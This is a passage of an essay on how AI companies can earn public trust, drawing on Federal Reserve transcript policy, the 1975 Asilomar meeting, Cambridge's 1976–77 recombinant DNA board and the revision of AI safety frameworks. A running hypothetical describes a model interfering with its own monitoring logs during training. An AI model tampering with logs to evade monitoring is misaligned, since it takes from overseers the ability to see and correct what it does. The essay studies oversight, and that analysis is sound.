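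Real meetings are rarely like that, and the staff thread wasn't. A reader would see one person raise an alarm, another explain it away, and eleven people add a thumbs-up. The company might have had good reasons to continue, but the thread would not show them well.

In another experiment published in 2014, De Fine Licht found that openness did less to increase acceptance of decisions that put people's lives or well-being at stake than of decisions about matters like culture and leisure. Decisions about dangerous AI models also put lives and well-being at stake. Her participants were judging Swedish public institutions, which are trusted much more than American AI companies, and they had no reason to doubt that the explanations they read were the real ones. A company that publishes its reasons can't count on the same confidence, because readers can't tell whether the reasons are real unless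 someone can compare them with the discussion that produced them.

### What an AI company could disclose

The most radical option is live disclosure, with outsiders reading the thread as staff write it. They would learn about the interference with the logs while there was still time to object, but people looking for ways to make a model evade monitoring would learn about it too. A debate about whether a model could help attack a power grid might contain instructions for doing it. The text could also end up in the training data of later models, which might then learn how the company tests them. Gonzalez wanted the Fed to release videotapes of its meetings after about two months, and Todd thinks that even this would have made real deliberation practically impossible. Engineers who knew that journalists were reading their channel would probably talk by phone instead.

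Delaying the transcripts would remove some of these dangers, because the company could fix a weakness before anyone read about it. But the Fed's five-year delay would be far too long. A company that adopted it in December 2026 would be releasing its arguments from December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT. Historians could use those transcripts, but they wouldn't help anyone decide whether to rely on a current model. Transcripts released after one year would be much more useful, but also more embarrassing, since most of the people in them would still have their jobs. The company would have to remove dangerous details, as the Fed removes confidential information about businesses and foreign central banks, and readers couldn't tell whether it had removed embarrassing ones too.

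If AI lab staff responded as Fed officials did, they would prepare better when they expected publication. The colleague who said the model was probably just clearing disk space might have checked first. But a junior engineer might also decide not to contradict a manager in writing, and the company could miss an important warning.

Staff could also avoid the record. The FOMC is small, meets on a fixed schedule and tries to follow the spirit of a federal open-government law, which discourages the whole committee from settling matters beforehand. But Greenspan used to visit governors individually in the week before a meeting to tell them which way he was leaning. An AI company has thousands of employees who can settle a question in a chat, in a corridor or on a call. In 2023, the federal judge James Donato found that Google had failed to preserve staff chats as evidence for an antitrust case.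 Google had let employees decide which chats to save, and unsaved ones disappeared after 24 hours. If a rule covered only the official meeting about releasing a model, the transcript might only show people agreeing to a decision they had already made.

The company could instead publish its reasons and any dissents. It might report that the model interfered with its logs in two of 500 test runs, that a named executive continued training because a second test found no sign of intent, and that two of nine reviewers objected, and quote their objections. This would keep half-formed thoughts private and leave out most of the dangerous detail. De Fine Licht's school experiment suggests that the company could also gain most of the acceptance that a fully open process would bring.

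Its main weakness is that the company writes the reasons after the decision. The executive might have continued because a delay was expensive and only later noticed that the second test made a better explanation. Dissents can also disappear. Calomiris (2020) argues that Fed officials negotiate potentially embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting, so they never appear as conflicting votes. Of the 76 dissenting votes between 1994 and 2013, regional presidents cast 72 and governors only four. Governors don't owe their jobs to the chairman, but they work in the same Washington buildings and have plenty of chances to settle disagreements quietly. Reviewers at an AI company also work alongside the people they review, and usually answer to the same chief executive. A long run of unanimous decisions could therefore mean that everyone agreed or that nobody dared to object.

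Giving an outside body confidential access addresses this problem most directly. Its members could read the original thread, interview the engineer and the manager, and tell the public whether the company's stated reasons matched the discussion. They might find that the company had made the decision because of cost, and they could see the details of an attack without publishing them. They couldn't listen to every phone call, but they could report that a company had no record of how it made a major decision. Staff would probably speak more freely in front of a few specialists than in front of the public, although the Fed studies didn't test this.

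The outside body would need to be independent, like any auditor, and have permission to publish bad news. Anthropic's embedded evaluators are an early attempt at this kind of access, which could make outsiders less dependent on leaks from staff.

A company can use more than one of these. In 2004, the Federal Reserve's *Federal Open Market Committee Transcripts* page described how the Fed published a statement shortly after each meeting, minutes about six weeks later, and transcripts after five years. An AI company could publish its reasons and dissents when it releases a model, let an outside body read the underlying discussion immediately, and publish an edited version of that discussion about a year later. The public could then check the outside body's work, and expecting that check would give the body more reason to report accurately.

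## Genetic engineers at Asilomar and citizens in Cambridge, Massachusetts

Publishing a transcript doesn't give the outsiders who read it any part in the decision. Two groups debated the dangers of genetic engineering in the 1970s, and only one included outsiders. In February 1975, biologists who had halted some of their own experiments met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide how to resume them. The following year, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, put a similar question to a panel of residents. The residents' panel probably did more than the much more famous Asilomar meeting to build confidence among people who lived near the laboratories.

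### The pause of 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. By 1973, they could cut DNA at chosen points, splice a gene from one species into a small ring of bacterial DNA called a plasmid, and let bacteria copy the result. They mostly used *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. In 1971, another biologist, Robert Pollack, phoned him to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) quotes the microbiologist Norton Zinder, who recalled that most people entering the field had trained in biochemistry or molecular biology and didn't know the usual procedures for avoiding infection.

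In July 1974, a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research, to write guidelines. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, scientists in a new field had never before voluntarily adopted a moratorium. Biologists were racing each other to make discoveries, so pausing was a greater sacrifice than issuing a statement of concern would have been.

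### Matching precautions to risks

About 150 scientists came to Asilomar, roughly 90 of them American and the rest from 12 other countries. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that Berg chose the final list himself. Sixteen journalists accepted invitations on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended. The organisers taped the sessions and told speakers they could ask them to switch off the recorder, but nobody did.

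The scientists couldn't estimate the risks well because they had stopped the experiments that would reveal them. They agreed to sort experiments by how dangerous they might be and to require stricter precautions for the more dangerous ones. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) set out four levels of precautions in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*.

| Level of risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
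|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that don't normally swap genes, with no sign that the product would be more harmful | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates a spray |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the lab, microbes that grow poorly outside it |
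| High | Making organisms that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers on the way out, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested microbes that can't spread |

The weakened microbes were the most original part of this scheme. Because they would die outside the laboratory, they added a second layer of protection if any escaped. The scientists also agreed to defer a few experiments, including work with DNA from the most dangerous germs. They planned to make precautions strictest at the start and change them as people learned more.

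On the last morning, participants received a statement that the organisers had spent the night writing. They argued over it until the lunch bell rang, when Berg called for a show of hands. Four or five people voted against it, including James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had signed the call for a pause. Stanley Cohen, a co-inventor of the technique, protested that he couldn't support a text without seeing its final wording. The next day, a new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

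Unlike the staff thread about a training run, Asilomar produced written categories, a recorded vote and rules that a funder could enforce.

### What the organisers left out

David Baltimore, an MIT biologist who opened the meeting, called recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" and then said that the meeting wasn't designed to deal with that. One of the working groups wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against military use. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) describes how the organisers left this out because some participants saw it as a question about the freedom of inquiry. The Soviet Union had already started a secret programme to make weapons with the technique. The omission shows how much the organisers could exclude by choosing the topics, even though a call for a treaty would hardly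 have stopped a government that went on to violate the Biological Weapons Convention.

They also left out the question of who should decide. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter saying that decisions about this research "must not be made without public participation". The participants never formally discussed it, and Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, later said most people "just read and threw away" the letter. No member of the group attended. One member, Jonathan King, thought that inviting a single left-wing critic to a conference of 150 people would have been "a set-up".

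Many members of the public had a different worry. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* quotes a 1975 New York Times report that linked the new technique to altering human beings and creating "armies of obedient slaves". Rules about gloves and airlocks did not address that fear, however far-fetched it was.

### A model of responsibility or a defence of control

Admirers of Asilomar can point out that scientists raised the alarm themselves, before anyone was hurt, and accepted rules that slowed their own work. Harold Green, a lawyer who spoke at the meeting, told the scientists they had set a moral precedent. The main restrictions lasted until the end of 1978.

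Critics think the scientists were also protecting their right to govern themselves. Some of the best evidence comes from Fredrickson, who was broadly sympathetic to them and became director of the NIH soon after the meeting. He writes that on the third evening a panel of lawyers described lawsuits, government regulation and the possibility that the secretary of labor would have the final say over the scientists' experiments. The scientists then "stiffened their resolve to close ranks" to show the world they could finish what they had begun.

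*Trust in Science* (Guttinger, 2017) discusses a similar motive behind scientists' 2015 call, modelled on Asilomar, to hold off on editing human embryos. By restraining themselves, the scientists could show the public that they were responsible and that further outside regulation was unnecessary.

Each account on its own seems to me only partly right, because people can sincerely fear an accident and also want to keep outsiders away from their work.

 

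The public learned from Asilomar that biologists saw a danger and took it seriously. As with the resignation at Anthropic, sincere concern could draw attention to a risk without making anyone more willing to rely on the people who created it.

### The hearings in Cambridge

In February 1976, Harvard placed a small notice in a local newspaper about a public meeting on its plan to "renovate" some laboratory space. The notice didn't mention recombinant DNA, and few people came. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how several Harvard biologists opposed the plan on safety grounds and invited a city councillor to watch the university's internal debate. In June, a weekly paper's cover story, "Biohazards at Harvard", reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking.

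The city council held its first hearing on June 23, the day the NIH published its full guidelines. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that residents flooded City Hall and that high school students opened the evening by singing "This Land is Your Land". In a recording on MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), Mayor Vellucci tells the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room, including him, didn't understand scientists' abbreviations. He also asked the dean of Harvard's public health school how he would feel if the laboratory were in his home town. The dean said he would sympathise with the mayor's position.

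On July 7, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, it covered experiments that required P3 or P4, the NIH's two strictest levels of physical containment. Harvard's new laboratory was to be a P3 facility. The council later extended the moratorium by three months, and it asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board.

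### Nine residents and a hundred hours

Sullivan (1976) explained his choice of members in a letter to the council. He rejected a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a board of scientists because the dispute was among scientists, and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones who hadn't already made up their minds.

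He appointed nine residents: the city's health commissioner, an infectious disease doctor, a public health nurse, a nun who worked for a hospital, a structural engineer, a businessman who had been mayor, a former councillor, a member of a neighbourhood committee, and Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University academic. None was a molecular biologist. The board wasn't perfectly neutral, since Krimsky was sympathetic to Science for the People and one official had picked all the members.

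The board met twice a week for about four months, according to Cambridge Day. The Harvard Crimson reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for 25 hours. The members ran the inquiry rather like a court, and the scientists had to persuade them that the research was safe enough.

The members of the Cambridge citizens' board unanimously concluded that P3 research could go ahead with extra precautions. They wrote in their report that people outside "the inner circles of the scientific establishment" should help to weigh the risks and benefits, and that a board of ordinary residents had an advantage over scientists because its members never worried about a university losing grants or researchers. Their agenda was narrow too, since they declined to consider the "philosophical issues" raised by genetic engineering, but it had been set by elected councillors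 and a city official rather than by the people who wanted to do the experiments.

Scientists on both sides of the dispute thought the board had done well. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually* quotes George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, praising the board's "sober judgement". It reports that Matthew Meselson, who disagreed with Wald about the research, was also impressed.

The council turned the board's advice into law on February 7, 1977, by nine votes to none. Even Vellucci, who had wanted a ban, voted for it, as The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reports. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines compulsory and added several rules:

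- P3 experiments had to use specially weakened microbes, and anything the NIH considered more hazardous was illegal in the city.
- Each institution had to train its staff, try to detect whether engineered microbes were surviving in their bodies, and report unusual illnesses to the health commissioner.
- Each institution's safety committee had to include at least one outsider, whom the city's health board would approve.
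- A new city committee would review proposals and visit laboratories. If the NIH relaxed its classification of an experiment, that committee still had to approve the change.

The fine for a violation was $200 a day, which Harvard could easily afford, but the commissioner could also close the laboratory. The restrictions hindered scientists. Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that the rules forbade work the NIH allowed, and wrote, "We need to be cloning now."

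### From advice to enforceable rules

Asilomar's scientists had asked their colleagues to follow a set of proposals. By 1977, Cambridge had three things that Asilomar had not provided.

Federal guidelines gave scientists a financial reason to comply, because a laboratory that broke them could lose its NIH funding. Companies that took no federal grants fell outside these funding rules. The NIH opened its advisory committee's meetings to the public, but it was also paying for most of the research it was supposed to restrain, which the biochemist Erwin Chargaff called a conflict of interest.

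Safety committees inside the universities reviewed each experiment before it began. Each committee had a community member who didn't depend on the university for a job and could see proposals that other residents could not.

The review board gave residents a chance to stop the research. It could only make recommendations, but it reported to a city with legal power over public health, and the city would have seriously considered a recommendation to refuse permission. This made the board's approval more convincing. If a board can only suggest improvements, the public can learn little from its approval about whether the members would have preferred a ban.

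In 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, also asked for lay members on the NIH's committee. Fredrickson feared that they wouldn't understand the science, but the National Library of Medicine says he later supported the change because it had reduced political tension.

### Safe years or good rules?

People might have come to accept genetic engineering without the residents' board, because nothing terrible happened. In 1979, the NIH relaxed its rules for *E. coli* after experiments with it had caused no harm and scientists had concluded that the laboratory strain was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. If that fully explains the public's acceptance, the board made no difference beyond keeping people occupied until the evidence came in.

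Neighboring Somerville provides a rough test because it had gone through the same accident-free years as Cambridge but had no ordinance. In early 1981, some 200 residents met to discuss a laboratory planned there by a new company, the Genetics Institute. One of its founders said he was willing to swallow anything it made. According to Scheffler, an alderman reminded the scientists that the technique had scared their own profession only five years earlier, and asked them to imagine how Somerville's residents felt. The company gave up on the site and met angry residents in Boston too, before settling in Cambridge in 1982.

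Biogen, another biotechnology company, had already chosen Cambridge, partly because, in one executive's words, "the battle has been fought" there. When Biogen asked to expand in 1982, no residents came to the hearing to object.

This comparison favours the rules, but the two cities also differed in other ways. Cambridge residents had lived near working laboratories for years, while Somerville was being asked to accept its first. Cambridge also needed money after a 1980 state law limited property taxes. The head of the Genetics Institute recalled Vellucci telling him privately that he wanted the company's jobs and taxes, but would "roast" him at the public hearing. The ordinance hadn't calmed everyone in Cambridge. At Biogen's first hearings, a former member of the review board said she and her neighbours were "very, very frightened".

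The rules and the safe years probably built public trust together, because an accident-free record is reassuring only if somebody would have noticed an accident. Cambridge law required laboratories to report unusual illnesses and allowed city officials to inspect the labs. In June 1982, a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. The company said the bacteria weren't dangerous, but its president still had to answer questions from city officials and ended up taking water samples from the sewers.

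Cambridge's protections were also weaker than residents may have assumed. In 1978, the council accidentally repealed the ordinance while passing another one, and by the following spring the city committee was losing so many members that its chairman expected that it would become unable to enforce anything. Scheffler found that the repeal came to light through a letter from Biogen asking to open a laboratory.

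The Cambridge Public Health Department's *Municipal Biosafety Oversight* (2023) claims that public seats on safety committees have built goodwill and credibility, and that recent local disputes about laboratories have concerned nuisances and housing. The department has an interest in praising a system it helps run, and it gives no survey figures. *Consensus from Controversy* (Feldman and Lowe, 2008) credits the strict ordinance and the open debate around it with making Cambridge unexpectedly friendly to business and anchoring the industry there. But biotechnology also flourished around San Francisco, where some companies chose towns with looser rules. An industry can evidently grow without lay oversight, though such oversight can help it get along with its neighbours.

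It is harder to say whether the ordinance made anyone safer. The experiments turned out much less dangerous than people had feared, so even a careless city might have escaped harm.

### AI companies ask the public

AI companies have also invited the public to help set rules. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Participants cast more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic used the results to write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model, and trained a small research model on it. The project, Collective Constitutional AI, showed that a company can turn public opinions into training material. The model performed about as well as one trained on Anthropic's own principles and showed less social bias on a standard test.

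Anthropic and its partner chose the question, wrote the first statements for people to vote on, and screened the statements that participants added. The result didn't bind Anthropic, which never released the research model as a product. Anthropic did later add one principle from the exercise, about disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

OpenAI's programme that year, Democratic Inputs to AI, gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to test ways of consulting the public about how AI should behave. The teams had more freedom over their methods, but OpenAI suggested the kinds of question and said from the start that it didn't, for now, intend the experiments to bind its decisions.

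In August 2025, OpenAI reported on a more practical exercise, in which it asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to rank possible answers to difficult requests. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, then revised some passages and rejected other suggestions. This gave the public some influence over real products, though OpenAI chose the requests and decided which disagreements mattered. Anthropic returned to a more conventional method in January 2026, when it published a long new constitution written by its staff with comments from outside experts.

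A sample of 1,000 people can represent a country much better than the nine people the city manager picked for the Cambridge board. But most participants in Anthropic's project cast a few dozen votes online, while the Cambridge members heard 75 hours of testimony from witnesses who disagreed with each other and then deliberated for another 25 hours. The companies also asked the public a much safer question, which was how a chatbot should behave. None of the companies' exercises let the public decide whether to build or release a more powerful model.

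In a closer equivalent to Cambridge, a panel of citizens would read the staff thread about the model that interfered with its logs, question the engineer and the manager, and say whether training should continue. The panel would need to report to someone who could stop the training. In Cambridge that was the city council, which didn't need Harvard's permission to act. An AI company could promise to obey its own panel, but unless someone else could enforce the promise, the company could withdraw it as soon as the panel said no.

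## Written safety promises that AI companies revise themselves

A written promise is useful even if the company can withdraw it, because outsiders can compare it with what the company later does. Since 2023, the leading AI companies have published rules of the kind the staff thread lacked. But each company writes its own rules, decides whether it has followed them, and can change them whenever it likes. When companies have changed a promise, they have usually weakened it.

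### Two promises from 2023

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over the next four years. This looked like a large sacrifice, because AI companies are short of chips, and a chip that runs safety experiments can't train the next product at the same time. But OpenAI didn't publish how much computing power it had or how much the team used, so nobody outside the company could check whether it kept the promise.

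The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen sources, that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. It was unclear whether the company owed the team 20% every year or 20% spread over four years. The public learned about the shortfall only because people talked; otherwise, the promise would have continued to impress outsiders while costing OpenAI very little.

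Also in July 2023, seven companies made eight commitments to the White House, such as testing models for dangers before release and protecting them from theft. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored the 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and would let a thief copy it. They averaged 17% on this, and 11 of them scored zero.

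Wang and colleagues gave a company a point only if its own publications showed that it had done what it promised. If they found no such evidence, the company got 0, the same score as if it had done nothing. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company might have good reason not to disclose how it guards its model weights. Some of the companies barely develop models of their own, so they had few weights to protect. Some scores could also be too high, because the researchers ignored leaks and news reports that might have contradicted a company's own account.

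The 17% is a fairly good measure of how much reason the public has to believe the promises, because the public has to rely on much the same evidence. It is a poor measure of safety, so it doesn't show that most companies leave their models unguarded.

The wording also weakened the promises. One of the 30 questions was whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety team, which almost any company could say it does. The first seven companies limited their promises to models more powerful than any then available, so the promises did not cover a new model that only matched a rival's. The White House also set up no system for checking whether companies complied.

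### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Companies' safety frameworks are more specific, since they set out which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research centre GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar documents, and laws in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on them.

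Anthropic grouped its precautions into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle germs. In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could build them faster than it could put the matching precautions in place. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement supporting a British government proposal, Anthropic called this promise "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy and emphasised that it was adopting the policy "unilaterally".

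Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in October 2024, was softer. If a model needed safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic would now "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", wording that the May 2025 version kept. The company could use temporary measures if its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy thought those measures would protect people as well as the required safeguards. By then, the promise to pause had narrowed to cases where a model still in training became as capable as one that already needed stronger security, and that security wasn't in place.

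When Anthropic introduced version 2.0, it also admitted to a few lapses in the policy's first year. In its public version history, Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round of tests three days late. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, explaining that the shorter one had encouraged rushed work. The explanation is plausible, and a company that wanted to look perfect wouldn't have disclosed the delay. But an outsider can't easily tell whether the company extended the interval because the old rule was flawed or because it was hard to meet.

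In May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote so that its third level of security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, made the biggest change. It separated what Anthropic would do regardless of other companies from what Anthropic thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic put the most demanding precautions in the second group and wrote of them, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

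Anthropic's reason was that overall risk depends on every developer. If one company stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has made it safe, and Anthropic's own precautions are worse. Anthropic decides whether either situation exists, mostly from evidence that the public can't see. In April 2026, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate, as every AI company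 already was.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account by someone at Anthropic, argues that the change was smaller than it looked, because the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop important promises if other developers didn't make similar ones. It concedes that readers could easily have seen the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning that the company couldn't back out later. Anthropic's own board can approve a change to the policy, and the company only has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect.

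A modest promise that a company means to keep is better than a bold one that it would abandon under pressure, so version 3.0 may be the more honest document. But it gives the public less protection when a promise would matter most, with competitors close behind and stopping expensive. People who had relied on the earlier promise also lost an assurance that sceptics had never counted on. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3 A Matter of Trust*, an online discussion of the change, includes a dispute over a remark that anyone with "the faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy would now feel betrayed.

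Anthropic also added promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and to have outsiders review the full text if a report covers an extremely capable model and leaves out important information. Version 3.2, in April 2026, allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, to request such reviews and gave it a say in who carries them out. The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July.

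Anthropic now also sets itself dated goals, though it doesn't treat them as firm commitments. One was to become at least as good at finding ways around its own biological weapons filters as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic achieved this on October 6, almost three months early, and includes the original goal for comparison. This goal is much easier to assess than a promise to "empower" a team, although Anthropic itself judged whether it had been met.

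### Measuring silent changes

Few people will compare two versions of a safety framework line by line. They will read the company's summary of the changes instead. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much those summaries leave out. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every version he could find of twelve companies' frameworks. Seven of the companies had published more than one labelled version, and he traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions.

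He counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firmly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what would happen as a result. He then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn about the change. Suppose that a company had promised to stop training if a model interfered with its logs in more than 1% of test runs, and now promises only to consider stopping. The change is *announced* if the company writes that it has loosened the rule, *partly announced* if it writes only that it has "updated our rules on log interference", and *silent* if it writes nothing about it. Zhu calculated two rates:

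*strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes*

*lenient rate = silent / all material changes*

If a company makes ten material changes, announces four, partly announces three and leaves out three, its strict rate is (3 + 3) / 10, or 60%, and its lenient rate is 3 / 10, or 30%.

The real figures were close to these. Companies had published some account of eight of the 12 revisions, which contained 392 material changes. They clearly described about a third of the changes, vaguely described another third, and didn't mention the rest, so 64% of the changes were silent on the strict measure and 30% on the lenient one.

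| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
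| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

Elon Musk's company xAI made the other four revisions and explained none of them, so no rate can be calculated for it, although its readers learned the least. In one revision, xAI dropped a rule that its models had to be dishonest less than half the time on a particular test and replaced it with general language about acceptable risk.

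Across all 12 revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies also made 173 new commitments, and counting these as changes lowers that share to about 48%. But adding a promise to publish a report doesn't necessarily make up for removing a promise to stop.

Companies also made weakenings silently more often than strengthenings, by 70% to 52% on the strict measure but only 33% to 30% on the lenient one. They were therefore about as likely to leave out a strengthening altogether as a weakening, but when they mentioned a weakening, they were more likely to be vague about it. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one danger threshold partly by AI progress speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x". It removed the number and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Microsoft went from discussing improvements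 to its framework every six months to every twelve, and described this as "adjusting the update cadence".

Meta was more candid about its revision. It had promised not to release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold, but now allows release if safeguards bring the risk down. Meta stated this plainly in its list of changes, so readers who dislike the new rule can at least object to it.

Zhu doesn't accuse anyone of hiding changes on purpose. People who write a summary may just be proudest of what they added. Long explanations didn't seem to help much either. Anthropic explained version 3.0 in more than 14,000 words and openly defended ending the unilateral pause, but didn't mention 27 of the 86 material changes. One of the omitted changes was the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

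Anthropic does better than its competitors in one respect: it has published marked-up copies that show every change in five of its revisions, though not in version 3.0, the largest revision. Zhu checked the marked-up copy of version 3.1 and found five material changes. Four weakened a commitment and one added something new. Anthropic had described that version as two minor updates that didn't significantly alter the policy, along with smaller edits for style and clarity. Readers can use the marked-up copy to judge which description is fairer. For most other companies' revisions, they would have to compare the old and new versions themselves.

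### How reliable the figures are

Zhu was the only person who classified the changes. He also wrote the classification rules, had a hypothesis about the results, and settled the disputed cases. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped with the first round of classification, and different Claude models did all the independent checks. The models agreed well with Zhu about whether a commitment had become weaker, but less well about whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly. On that question, the two other Claude versions scored about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, below the 0.667 that researchers usually want before drawing even tentative conclusions.

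The lenient rate is the least reliable figure. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate drops to 49% when changes are counted by document section instead of by individual commitment. Zhu also had no comparable figures for other industries, so 64% may be normal for corporate policies. The rates count every material change equally, whether a company has shortened a list or given up a promise to pause.

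The finding that most changes to existing commitments weakened them is more robust. It still holds if Zhu leaves out any one company, and if Zhu excludes changes that strengthened a commitment in one way and weakened it in another.

Some of these promises now have legal force. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework, and to publish a justification within 30 days if they materially change it. A company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. The fine discourages companies from breaking their promises, but it also gives them a reason to promise less. Anthropic keeps a separate "compliance framework" to satisfy such laws. Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the three earlier versions from the site that hosts it, so readers can see the list of changes but can't check it against those versions.

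A justification also doesn't have to identify every change. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% for the five afterwards, but eight revisions are too few to show what the law did. Zhu proposes that companies list each material change and its direction. This would take little work, and a company with nothing to hide would lose little by doing it.

### Scorecards

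Several groups grade the companies so that the public doesn't have to read the frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%, because almost none of the frameworks included features such as a numerical limit on acceptable risk. The study graded only documents, so a careful company with a thin framework would score badly. Most of the companies with more than one version of their framework have revised it since the study, so the old scores don't show whether the current promises are better or worse.

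The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers conduct as well as documents. In the Winter 2025 edition, its panel of experts gave the highest overall grade, a C+, to Anthropic and OpenAI, and gave no company better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The institute also campaigns on the issue. It organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated therefore has little reason to accept the grades, even if they are right, much as a campaigner would distrust grades from an industry association.

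These scorecards rely heavily on what companies publish, so they pressure companies to publish more. They are much less useful for checking whether a company keeps its written promises.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's list

The October 2026 exchange between Nathan Calvin and Dario Amodei began when someone leaked a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, complained on October 19 that the company's response to the leak avoided the main issue. Calvin's list of nine items included the retreat from the pause, and Amodei replied on October 21 with nine decisions he considered costly but good for safety.

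Sales lost to a safety measure can pass Spence's test for a credible signal, because the net loss may be larger for a careless company than for a careful one. Any company that blocks dangerous questions gets good publicity, but one that fears a biological attack also gets protection it values.

| What Amodei listed | Does it meet the test? |
|---|---|
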